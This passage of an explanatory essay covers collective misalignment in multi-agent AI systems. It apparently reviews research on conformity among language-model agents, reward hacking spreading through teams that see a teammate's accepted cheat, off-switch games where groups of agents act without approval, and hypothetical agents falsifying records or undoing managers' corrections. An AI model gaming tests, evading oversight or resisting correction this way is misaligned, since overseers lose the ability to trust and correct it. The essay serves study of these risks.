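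The choice also affects who should be held responsible for what a collective does. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* notes that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents with goals, and tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, could themselves bear responsibility under certain conditions. A collective of AI systems would be both a group, like a company, and an AI system. But the discursive dilemma is a reason not to treat every such collective as an agent. A group that votes on each question separately may hold views that no single agent could coherently act on, so whether there is one agent to hold responsible may depend on how the group makes decisions.

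We can judge a collective's alignment without settling this, by comparing its joint behaviour with what an aligned agent would do with the same information and powers. That comparison is as easy for a loose crowd as for a tightly run firm, but correcting the crowd's behaviour is harder. A collective has no weights of its own to retrain, so people have to change its members or how those members work together, and they may lack the authority to do either.

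## How conformity can hold a collective to a position its members do not favour

A collective can stay at one position even when all its members lean towards the opposite one, if each member goes along with what the others seem to think. Committees do this when everyone privately doubts a plan but thinks the others support it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that groups of language models can get stuck in a similar way, and derived a condition for when this happens.

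### Fifty agents and two opinions

Their main experiments used groups of 50 agents, all running on one model, in which each agent supported one of two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it what each of the others supported and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent did not see its own earlier opinion and remembered nothing from previous steps. The researchers gave the agents new random names every time and shuffled their order so that no agent could become a leader. The prompt did not tell the agents to agree.

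The study covered nine models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. It used 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, and a few trivial, such as cats against dogs.

The results depended on both the model and the topic. When agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 70% of the agents started in favour of biological sex classification, some groups returned to self-identification and others moved entirely to biological sex classification. When 90% started in favour of it, almost every group stayed with it. On energy, Gemma groups ended up supporting renewables wherever they started. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B, given the same choice about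 gender, returned to self-identification every time.

### The choice rule

The chance that an agent picks the first opinion turned out to follow one formula for almost every model and pair:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the balance of opinion, the number of agents for the first opinion minus the number for the second, divided by the total. It ranges from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, when everyone supports the first. The strength of conformity is β, and h is the model's bias towards the first opinion. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1. A higher β makes the S steeper, so a small majority has a larger effect. The bias shifts the curve sideways, so an agent with h = 0.2 chooses as an unbiased agent would if another 10% of the group had switched to the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula for magnets,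 in which atoms tend to line up with each other and with an outside field.

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent that sees an even split picks the opinion it favours with probability ½[tanh(0.4) + 1], or about 69%. The group moves towards that opinion when the next agent's chance of picking it is higher than the share of members who already support it.

| Members against the favoured opinion | Members for it | Chance that the next agent picks it | Tendency of the group |
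|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 69% | towards the favoured opinion |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | towards the favoured opinion |
| 71.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% | none, but unstable |
| 80% | 20% | 17% | away from the favoured opinion |
| 94% | 6% | 6% | none, and stable |

A group that starts with 60% of its members against the favoured opinion recovers and settles with about 99% in favour, but a group that starts with 80% against settles at about 94% against. The dividing line is about 71.5% against. Near that line, one more opponent lowers the chance of a favourable choice by more than it lowers the share of supporters, so any drift away from the line grows. Near 94%, one more opponent lowers the chance by less than the share, so the group returns to about 94% after a small change.

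A group can stay on the side it disfavours only if two conditions hold. The first is that β must be greater than 1. Otherwise a shift in the group's balance never produces a larger shift in its members' choices, and a majority can't sustain itself. The bias must also be weaker than a critical value that depends on β:

|h| < h_c(β) = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 the critical bias is about 0.266, so a group can get stuck on the opinion its members don't favour if their bias is 0.2, but not if it is 0.3. At an even split, an agent picks the favoured opinion 69% of the time with the weaker bias and 77% of the time with the stronger one. Someone testing agents individually might treat the two as nearly the same.

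A stuck group may eventually escape. In a group of 50, about 47 members oppose the favoured opinion at the resting point, and if 11 or so switched at about the same time, the group would probably recover. Such a switch is unlikely to happen soon, and much less likely in a larger group.

### How many opinions are at risk

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for each model and pair. The condition held for over 60% of pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini). To test the condition, they took 20 random pairs per model and started groups with 95% of the members against the favoured opinion. The condition predicted well whether groups would stay against the favoured opinion on a given pair or return to it.

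These percentages are the share of pairs on which a disfavoured consensus would last if it arose. They do not measure how often one would arise; the researchers put the disfavoured majority in place themselves.

The risk may grow with scale. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families compared. As group size increased from 20 to 500, conformity stayed level or rose slightly, while bias tended to weaken.

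### Why a shift can outlast its cause

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the same members can settle with 99% for an opinion or with 94% against it. Even complete knowledge of the members therefore isn't enough to predict the group's position, which also depends on the group's history. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis, and the standard example is iron that stays magnetised after the magnet is removed.

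De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding agents with a fixed opinion to a group and later removing them. The group then kept its new position on the gender pair but returned to its old one on renewable energy, even though the fixed agents in the energy case had outnumbered the original members by more than four to one. The outcomes differed because only the gender pair met the condition for a lasting disfavoured consensus.

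The agents in these groups had no memory, and their weights did not change. The influence lasted only because each agent's choice became part of what the next agent saw. An examiner who questioned one of these agents outside the group would find it unchanged, which matters to anyone who later tries to restore the collective's alignment.

### Groups of different sizes

A group can also reach a position its members disfavour through ordinary interaction, without anyone setting up a majority beforehand. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) studied agents that never see the whole group. Two agents at a time each choose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. Each agent knows only what happened in its last five encounters. Running very large groups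 this way would cost too much, so the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups.

In groups of 24, interaction often strengthened a preference agents already had, but it could also create one. Individual agents' tendencies between the words "her" and "his" were nearly identical across the four models, yet groups running on two of the models settled on "her" and groups running on the other two settled on "his". Interaction sometimes reversed a preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more came to prefer "gay".

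Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" was 60% in groups of 3, 72% in groups of 10, 98% in groups of 100 and practically 100% in groups of 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested groups of ten could see a mild tendency and not realise that groups of a thousand would settle on the same word practically every time.

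However, the game rewards agents for matching each other, so they are supposed to conform. Flint and colleagues also use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and collective preferences, which they say doesn't directly correspond to misalignment with human values.

### The same choice without any influence

Members that share a model and similar instructions often make the same choice without influencing one another. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name, Anthropic describes a writing workshop in which several agents, across several runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject.

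The same tendency can be wasteful. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. This is a reasonable plan for one agent in a queue, but it works very badly when every agent does it. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

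Suppose ten agents each make a certain mistake 5% of the time. The chance that more than half of them are wrong at once is about three in a million if they err independently, but 5% if they are perfectly synchronised, because then all ten make the mistake together. The average number of wrong agents is 0.5 either way, so measuring only the average would miss this difference.

Hiding the members' opinions from one another would prevent conformity, but it would not stop ten agents from independently making the same mistake. Using different models would be more likely to help with that. A shared mistake could also lead a large majority of a collective to favour something they would normally disfavour, and conformity could then preserve that majority after somebody had corrected the mistake.

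Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude models. But when many agents face the same situation, it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would.

### From opinions to alignment

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee a safe collective. This is probably true, but their experiments are weaker evidence for it than they look, partly because they count a collective as misaligned whenever it departs from the position it would have reached from an even split. On this definition, a group that leans towards cats but settles on dogs is misaligned. So is a group with a harmful bias that a sensible majority holds in check, which means conformity can protect people as well as harm them. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), which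 compares groups of people and of language models on a reasoning task, reports that the models follow their peers more closely than people do, and that this helps when the majority has the better answer and hurts when it has the worse one.

The prompt also gives no facts, reasons or consequences, so an agent has little to go on except the list of what others support. As printed in the study, the prompt doesn't name the two options separately, so an agent in a unanimous group would never see the alternative. The researchers tried five versions of the introduction and found the same S-shaped curve each time, though the wording may affect whether some pairs are stuck or recoverable. All five versions kept the list and the demand to reply with only an opinion. Where a model could reason before answering, the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum.

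Agents conform much less when a question has a right answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same false answer from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the false one 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time if they reasoned first. By comparison, an agent with β = 2 and h = 0.2 follows a unanimous majority against its own preference 96% of the time. A group whose members conformed as rarely as these 12 models would abandon the wrong answer almost at once. Questions about values may fall somewhere in between, because a model often has reasons to draw on but no way to check the answer.

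Reasoning and discussion don't entirely remove the problem. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. After discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right. Conformity may explain only part of this failure, since some agents may never have mentioned what they alone knew.

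### When agents copy actions

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can change one another's behaviour. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. He forbade them to write code just to pass a test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with a medium amount of reasoning.

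When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the objections to the opinion experiments do not apply to this result, because these agents were reasoning, acting and breaking an explicit rule. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), cheating also spread suddenly through a swarm of 100 agents that Google DeepMind had set to work on mathematical problems, and agents that tried to counter it lacked the tools.

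Conformity is only one explanation of Vaid's result. The record also showed agents a method that worked, and the word "accepted" may have looked like permission. Of 68 agents that had no record and no teammate to imitate, but read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. The result also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

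The experiments also do not show that a whole collective stays shifted. In networks of 256 agents, where one agent cheated in every round and nobody's work carried a label, the share of the others who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Vaid did not remove the original cheater to see whether the rest would stop. On a second programming problem, nobody cheated.

He tested whether individual agents kept cheating when they moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. The habit seems to have persisted mostly through the agent's own conversation history, whereas De Marzo's agents had no memory and the shift persisted through the opinions of the agents around them.

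### How easily bad ideas spread

An idea can also spread from agent to agent by persuasion, without majority support. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. The experiments used a team of six coding agents and a chain of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting. If agents adopt an idea in a fraction p of meetings, it keeps spreading only if each agent that holds it meets more than 1/p others. An idea adopted in one meeting out of five therefore keeps spreading only if each agent that holds it meets more than five others.

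Papadopoulos and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring. Harmful ideas spread less well than benign ones, and the most capable models tended to be more resistant, with some exceptions. Agents with tasks passed ideas on less than idle agents did, mostly because the work distracted them. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and a warned agent often talked the other one out of the idea. On a simulated social network, ideas did not spread through posts alone. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found attempts to spread ideas but no great successes. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

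Anderson takes this to mean that such spread is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that it might instead reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would emerge and spread in real swarms.

Vaid's results also suggest caution, because a warning may work much less well against something that looks like approved work. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record carried no labels, compared with 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted. An agent can recognise a strange message with instructions to copy it, but a teammate's accepted code looks like an ordinary precedent. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

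## Whether corrigible agents form a corrigible collective

A collective that settles on a bad position is much less dangerous if people can stop it. Making every member corrigible might not ensure that they can, because corrigibility might not be compositional, just as the boiler case showed that alignment is not. Corrigibility is easier to study mathematically than alignment, because researchers already have a simple model of it, the off-switch game.

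### Why a single agent would wait for permission

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would leave the switch alone. Their agent wants whatever is best for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three choices:

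- It can act at once, without giving the person a say.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either approves it or switches the agent off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting for her decision is worth 7, because a person who knows her own interests will allow the action if it is good and switch the agent off, which is worth 0, if it is bad. The agent doesn't mind being switched off in the bad case because it never wanted to harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

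Waiting helps the agent only because the person's decision carries information about whether the action is good. If the agent were instead switched off by lightning, which is equally likely to strike in the good case and the bad one, waiting would never beat the better of the other two choices. Real people judge better than chance but make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the agent waits only if e is below 30%. An agent that is 95% sure the action is good waits only if e is below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

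Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turn this trade-off into an exact threshold. They assume that the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the person approves an action of value u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)). A higher β means that the person makes more mistakes, especially when little is at stake. The agent then waits exactly when

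|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects a benefit between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if the expected benefit is higher and switches itself off if it is lower. Doubling σ makes the range four times as wide, while doubling β halves it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which covers any pattern of belief and error, calls both of these assumptions typically unrealistic, so the exact numbers are only illustrative.

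This is a fragile basis for corrigibility. An agent that becomes confident about what people want stops deferring to anyone who makes mistakes, and designers can't keep it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how agents treat human override, cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys them literally. In the model, the person is also the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In a collective, the other members are an obvious source.

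### Two agents in a crisis

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents that choose at the same time. What is best for one may now depend on what the others do, so they look for Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Some games have several, and some have none unless the agents can choose at random, which Agrawal and colleagues leave out. They define two kinds of corrigibility:

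- An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents switch themselves off, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off.
- A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, each agent would do at least as well by waiting as by doing anything else.

An earlier version of the paper illustrates the difference with a crisis. Two nations each have an AI system that responds to cyber threats, and both systems detect a danger to the world's undersea cables. The table lists the payoff to A's nation first and the payoff to B's second.

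| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B switches off, A gets 5 by waiting and only 4 by acting, so A is individually corrigible, and so is B. If both wait, diplomats can coordinate a response and each nation gets 6. This is an equilibrium, since a system that acted instead would get only 4. But the group is not corrigible, because both acting is also an equilibrium: each gets 3, and would get only 2 by waiting.

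A bad equilibrium can exist without being likely. Suppose A thinks that B will act with probability q and will otherwise wait. Acting is then worth 4 − q to A and waiting is worth 6 − 4q, so A should act only if q is above two thirds. A system that had no idea what the other would do, and so set q at 50%, would wait. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that developers make conservative assumptions about adversaries, which might push q above two thirds between hostile states. It would be strange to set q that high between two departments of one company.

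The definition is still reasonable for a safety guarantee, since a designer usually can't choose which equilibrium the agents reach. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) uses an even stricter definition, under which a game is corrigible only if its sole equilibrium is for both agents to defer. But "incorrigible" covers both groups that are certain to escape oversight and groups that would escape it only if each member were very suspicious of the others.

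Communication might help the systems reach the good equilibrium, but a promise to wait is weak evidence. A system that meant to act would have reason to make the same promise, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other waits. Waiting visibly works better than promising to, because if B can see that A has already waited, B gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting. Agrawal and colleagues mention communication and taking turns as possible remedies. Rules that reward waiting could also change the payoffs.

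### When the effects of actions add up

The crisis is only an illustration, because it has two overseers with different interests. In the model behind the theorems, all the agents share one overseer and want what is best for her, although they may disagree about what that is. Let u₁ be the benefit if only agent A acts and u₂ the benefit if only agent B acts. Whether corrigibility is compositional depends on the benefit if both act.

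If that benefit is u₁ + u₂, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. To see why, suppose B acts. If A acts too, the total is u₁ + u₂, and if A switches off, it is u₂. If A waits, the overseer chooses between these two totals. In the model, her chance of picking each one depends only on the difference between them, which is u₁, the same as if A were alone. B's action therefore adds the same amount to all three of A's choices and can't change which is best. The same is true if B waits. Agrawal and colleagues' result holds for any number of agents and almost any beliefs.

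Two agents fixing bugs in unrelated programs might nearly meet this condition. But many collectives exist because their members' actions do not simply add up, as with the four specialists who could complete a job together but almost never alone.

In such cases, an agent's decision depends on its marginal contribution, the difference its action makes given what the other agent does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that A will wait while B acts exactly when A, on its own, would wait for permission to take an action worth that contribution. Suppose σ and β are both 1 and A expects a benefit of 0.4 from its action. Alone, A waits, since 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. Now suppose that doing both actions adds 0.15 to the sum of their separate benefits. If B acts, A expects to contribute 0.55, so it acts too. If B is in the same position, both acting is an equilibrium, even though each agent would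 pass a test of corrigibility alone.

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because the slightest departure from it breaks the guarantee. But a slight departure changes the behaviour of few agents. An extra 0.15 matters only to agents that expected a benefit between 0.35 and 0.5, and an extra 0.01 only to those between 0.49 and 0.5. A designer who knew how large the interaction effects could be might leave a margin for them. Interaction can also make an agent more willing to wait. If doing both actions loses 0.15 because they overlap, an agent that expects 0.6 would act if the other agent did not, but wait if it did.

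Leaving a margin is harder in a large group. Suppose each agent expects a benefit of 0.1 from its own action, and each pair of agents acting together adds 0.05. With two agents, each can expect to contribute at most 0.15, well within the limit. With ten, an agent that sees the other nine act expects to contribute 0.1 + 9 × 0.05, or 0.55, and everyone acting becomes an equilibrium. A developer who tested the agents in pairs would find nothing wrong. This example assumes that the effects keep accumulating, which they may not. Agrawal and colleagues say it is unclear how corrigibility scales beyond two agents when effects are not additive.

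### When agents disagree about each other's actions

The published version of the paper replaces the crisis with an example that fits its formal model. A firm is considering two advertising campaigns. Agent A can launch one and agent B the other, and a marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, A's gets 40% of the budget and B's 60%, so the benefit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to bring in 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48. The manager knows the true figures but sometimes makes mistakes, with β = 1.

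Each agent is corrigible on its own, but only barely, since 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. Yet the only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking. If A waits while B launches, the manager might decide to run B's campaign alone, which A expects to lose money. By launching, A ensures that 40% of the budget goes to the campaign it considers better.

A's limit also changes. Given that B launches, A's contribution is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which A expects to be 0.384, less than the 0.48 it expected from acting alone. But because only 40% of the budget is at stake, A is also much less uncertain about the size of its contribution, and its limit falls from 0.5 to 0.16. An interaction can therefore make an agent incorrigible by lowering the stakes.

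An agreement to wait might hold in the crisis, but it would not hold here. If both waited, A would expect 0.39 and B 0.40, compared with the −0.10 and 0.10 they expect when both launch. But even if A were certain that B would wait, A would expect slightly more from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39).

Communication could also help by changing what the agents believe. They are estimating the same two numbers, and in the model each knows that the other disagrees but learns nothing from the disagreement. If they shared their evidence and concluded that the campaigns were equally promising, each would expect its marginal contribution to be zero, so neither would launch without permission if the other did. Agrawal and colleagues list this kind of learning as a question for future work. It may matter a lot for agents running on the same AI model, which would often start with nearly the same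 beliefs.

Agrawal and colleagues also count some fairly harmless behavior as incorrigible, because an agent that switches itself off instead of waiting fails their definition of corrigibility. They map the equilibria for agents that each expect the two campaigns to do equally well. Within the range of beliefs they plot, these groups sometimes fail to be corrigible, but in every equilibrium where a group fails, an agent switches itself off and no agent launches without approval. For some other beliefs in that range there is no equilibrium, so the group is neither corrigible nor incorrigible by their definitions.

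Other assumptions probably make the model too optimistic. It has a single overseer who knows the true value of every option, and Agrawal and colleagues expect several overseers with different interests to make matters worse. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. Dable-Heath and colleagues note that agents that share a person's goals can still conflict if their beliefs about those goals differ. They also calculate that in some games an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational, which shows how hard such systems are to predict.

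All of these agents wait because they calculate that waiting is the better choice, so anything that changes the calculation can change their behaviour. When today's language models defer, it is mostly because their developers trained them to. This trained deference could be more or less robust than the calculated kind, and neither paper tested it in real models.

### Putting deference first

An agent could instead value deference directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five objectives in order of priority:

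1. Wait for human approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid closing off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without permission. Suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1 and closing off options is all or nothing. The weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, closes off options and fails at the task. An agent that acts without permission scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, even if it does everything else perfectly.

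Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits in a single decision. The proof assumes that designers can give an agent exactly these objectives and measure each of them correctly. It doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about what people want, or the overseer to be rational.

Nayebi does not analyse a group of independently built agents, but the argument for a single decision seems to apply there too. A's 7 points for waiting depend only on A's own choice. B's action may change how well A's task goes, but as long as the task score stays between −1 and 1, it can't outweigh the 14-point difference between waiting and acting. Neither the reinforcing effect of 0.15 nor the rival advertising campaign would be enough to change an agent's decision to wait.

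But these agents ask permission for everything, so as the collective grows, the reviewer who could check 200 actions a day would soon have a queue. Permission also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that a fully corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves whatever it proposes. If the two agents in the boiler case had both asked, a busy manager looking at one request at a time might well have approved both.

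### Agents that create other agents

Nayebi also claims guarantees for agents that work over many rounds and create other agents. These guarantees require a corrigible agent's descendants to be corrigible too, and his theorem ensures this by defining agent creation so that each new agent inherits all five objectives. The descendants' corrigibility therefore comes from an assumption about how agents are created, not from the ranking. A company that controls all the software for starting new agents could perhaps make this assumption true, but nobody could do so in a marketplace where the agents have different owners.

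Someone might also tamper with a descendant's objectives. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop, which is known to be impossible. The proof does not rule out checking a particular agent, and Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

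The proof for many rounds also depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares about the future might act without permission now to gain more later, so the penalty for doing so has to exceed anything it could gain afterwards. Let γ be the weight the agent gives the next round relative to the present one. Nayebi finds that choosing larger weights for the safety objectives is enough only if γ is below a limit, which is one third in the simple case above. If an agent cares about next week nearly as much as today, its γ is far above that limit. For more patient agents, he proposes clipping the rewards, or capping their size. Capping every round equally wouldn't work when γ is one half or more, because it would shrink the present penalty along with the future gains. Later rewards would need a tighter cap, and the proof doesn't include a way to impose one.

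Small errors in learning or planning also weaken the guarantee. If the agent has learned its objectives perfectly and plans perfectly, the theorem gives a zero chance of a violation. Otherwise it gives an upper bound on that chance, which grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at one quarter, the bound for ten rounds is about 350,000 times the bound for one. The true risk could be far lower than the bound, but the guarantee is of little use for an agent that runs for hours unless its errors are minuscule.

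A collective may not need every member to wait unconditionally. In the crisis game, if B knows that A will wait no matter what, B does best by waiting, and the equilibrium in which both act disappears. In the advertising example, the result depends on which agent always waits. If A does, B expects 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from launching, so B also waits. If B does, A still launches.

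## What incomplete alignment can mean

If one agent in a pair always waits for approval and the other doesn't, the pair is only partly corrigible. Most real collectives will probably also be partly aligned, but "partly aligned" can mean at least five different things, which need different remedies and are easy to mistake for one another.

### Five kinds of incompleteness

Suppose a hospital uses ten agents to schedule its operations. They rely on a value model, which is an internal or written representation of what people want and how much each thing matters.

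The value model may be a subset proxy, meaning that it leaves out some values. For example, the agents might consider safety, waiting times and cost, but not whether patients keep the same surgeon. They would then move a frightened patient to an unfamiliar surgeon to save two minutes. Every figure the hospital tracks would hold steady or improve, so an observer might learn of the problem only from complaints.

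A tradeoff proxy includes every value but weighs them against each other wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys a restaurant's ingredients and prepares its meals. The agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and for the same number of meals it always prefers more satisfied customers. But under some weightings, its highest-ranked plan is to buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

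Hospital agents would swap a patient's surgeon to save two minutes whether they ignored the value of keeping the same surgeon or just gave it too little weight. An observer therefore can't distinguish a missing value from an underweighted one by watching ordinary decisions. Offering the agents two schedules that differ only in whether patients keep their surgeons is a better test. Agents that give any weight to keeping the same surgeon will always choose the schedule that does, while agents that ignore it have no reason to prefer either.

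Alignment may also hold only in some situations. In the last week before a government target falls due, the agents might record patients as having declined surgery when nobody had asked them, yet keep honest records the rest of the year. This case is hard to classify because the agents may never have cared about honesty, and may have had no reason to falsify records until that week. If so, a value was missing all year, and training them to behave well in that week might leave the same fault to appear elsewhere.

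In a collective, some members may be aligned and others not. Suppose ten agents schedule operations at a hospital with ten theatres. Nine treat all patients equally, and one favours those of a private clinic. If the biased agent books a single theatre, it can distort a tenth of the schedule, and the others may correct even that. If it is the orchestrator, it can distort the whole schedule. Inspecting the agents one by one would show nine out of ten to be aligned in both cases.

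Finally, agents can have good goals but refuse correction, or have bad goals but accept it. Agents with good goals might restore their own schedule whenever a manager overrides it, because they are sure it is better for patients. They might usually be right, and nobody would notice a problem until a manager tried to change something.

Corrigible agents with worse goals look worse at first than incorrigible agents with better goals, but may eventually do better. Suppose the incorrigible agents always get 5% of decisions wrong, while the corrigible ones start at 20% and managers eliminate a quarter of the remaining errors each month. After five months, the corrigible agents make fewer errors, if the managers can recognise the errors.

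### What a percentage leaves out

Someone who calls the hospital's agents "90% aligned" could mean any of these:

| What is incomplete | What "90% aligned" might mean | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The agents count nine of ten values | They give up the tenth whenever it costs anything |
| Weights | Every weight is within 10% of the right one | Close decisions go the wrong way |
| Situations | The agents act well in 90% of situations | Anything could happen in the rest |
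| Members | Nine of ten agents are aligned | The tenth might be the orchestrator |
| Correction | The agents accept nine of ten corrections | They might refuse the order to stop |

Even if everyone knows which kind of incompleteness the number refers to, it may be a poor guide to the harm. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People score the setting that sends both trains straight on at 0.9, the two settings that turn one train at 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting that turns both at 0, because the trains then crash. An agent that agrees on the first three settings but scores the crash at 1 agrees with people on 75% of settings, yet ranks the crash highest. A second agent that scores the first setting correctly at 0.9 but the others wrongly at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 agrees with people on only 25% of settings, yet makes the right choice.

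Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so an agent could agree with people on 99.9% of them and still prefer the worst one. How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the agent steers the world towards whatever its value model ranks highest. Cross and colleagues note that they have shown only that such value models exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

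Test scores have a similar problem. *Is alignment even falsifiable?* observes that a model could pass 1,000 safety tests out of 1,000 because it is cooperating only for the moment. Luck could also explain a perfect score. A system that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. A collective of such systems taking 10,000 actions an hour would get about 30 wrong.

### Gaps that no instruction can close

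Better instructions would help, but they can't remove every gap. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward that a designer gives an AI system with a contract between people. Economists define a complete contract as an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts are almost never complete. An agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

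Contracts have gaps for several reasons. People can't foresee everything, and writing down everything they do foresee would cost too much. Courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't verify. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap because they expect to know more when they renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

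Specifying the measurable parts of a task more precisely can worsen performance on the rest. The economists Holmström and Milgrom argued that paying teachers according to test scores draws effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may therefore work better, even though it ignores useful information.

Contracts between people still work fairly well because courts and social norms cover what the contracts leave out. Imagine a robot and a human worker who each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on vases. The worker's contract doesn't mention vases either, but she walks around the vase. She knows that if she broke it, her employer might charge her for the damage, her reputation might suffer and she would feel ashamed.

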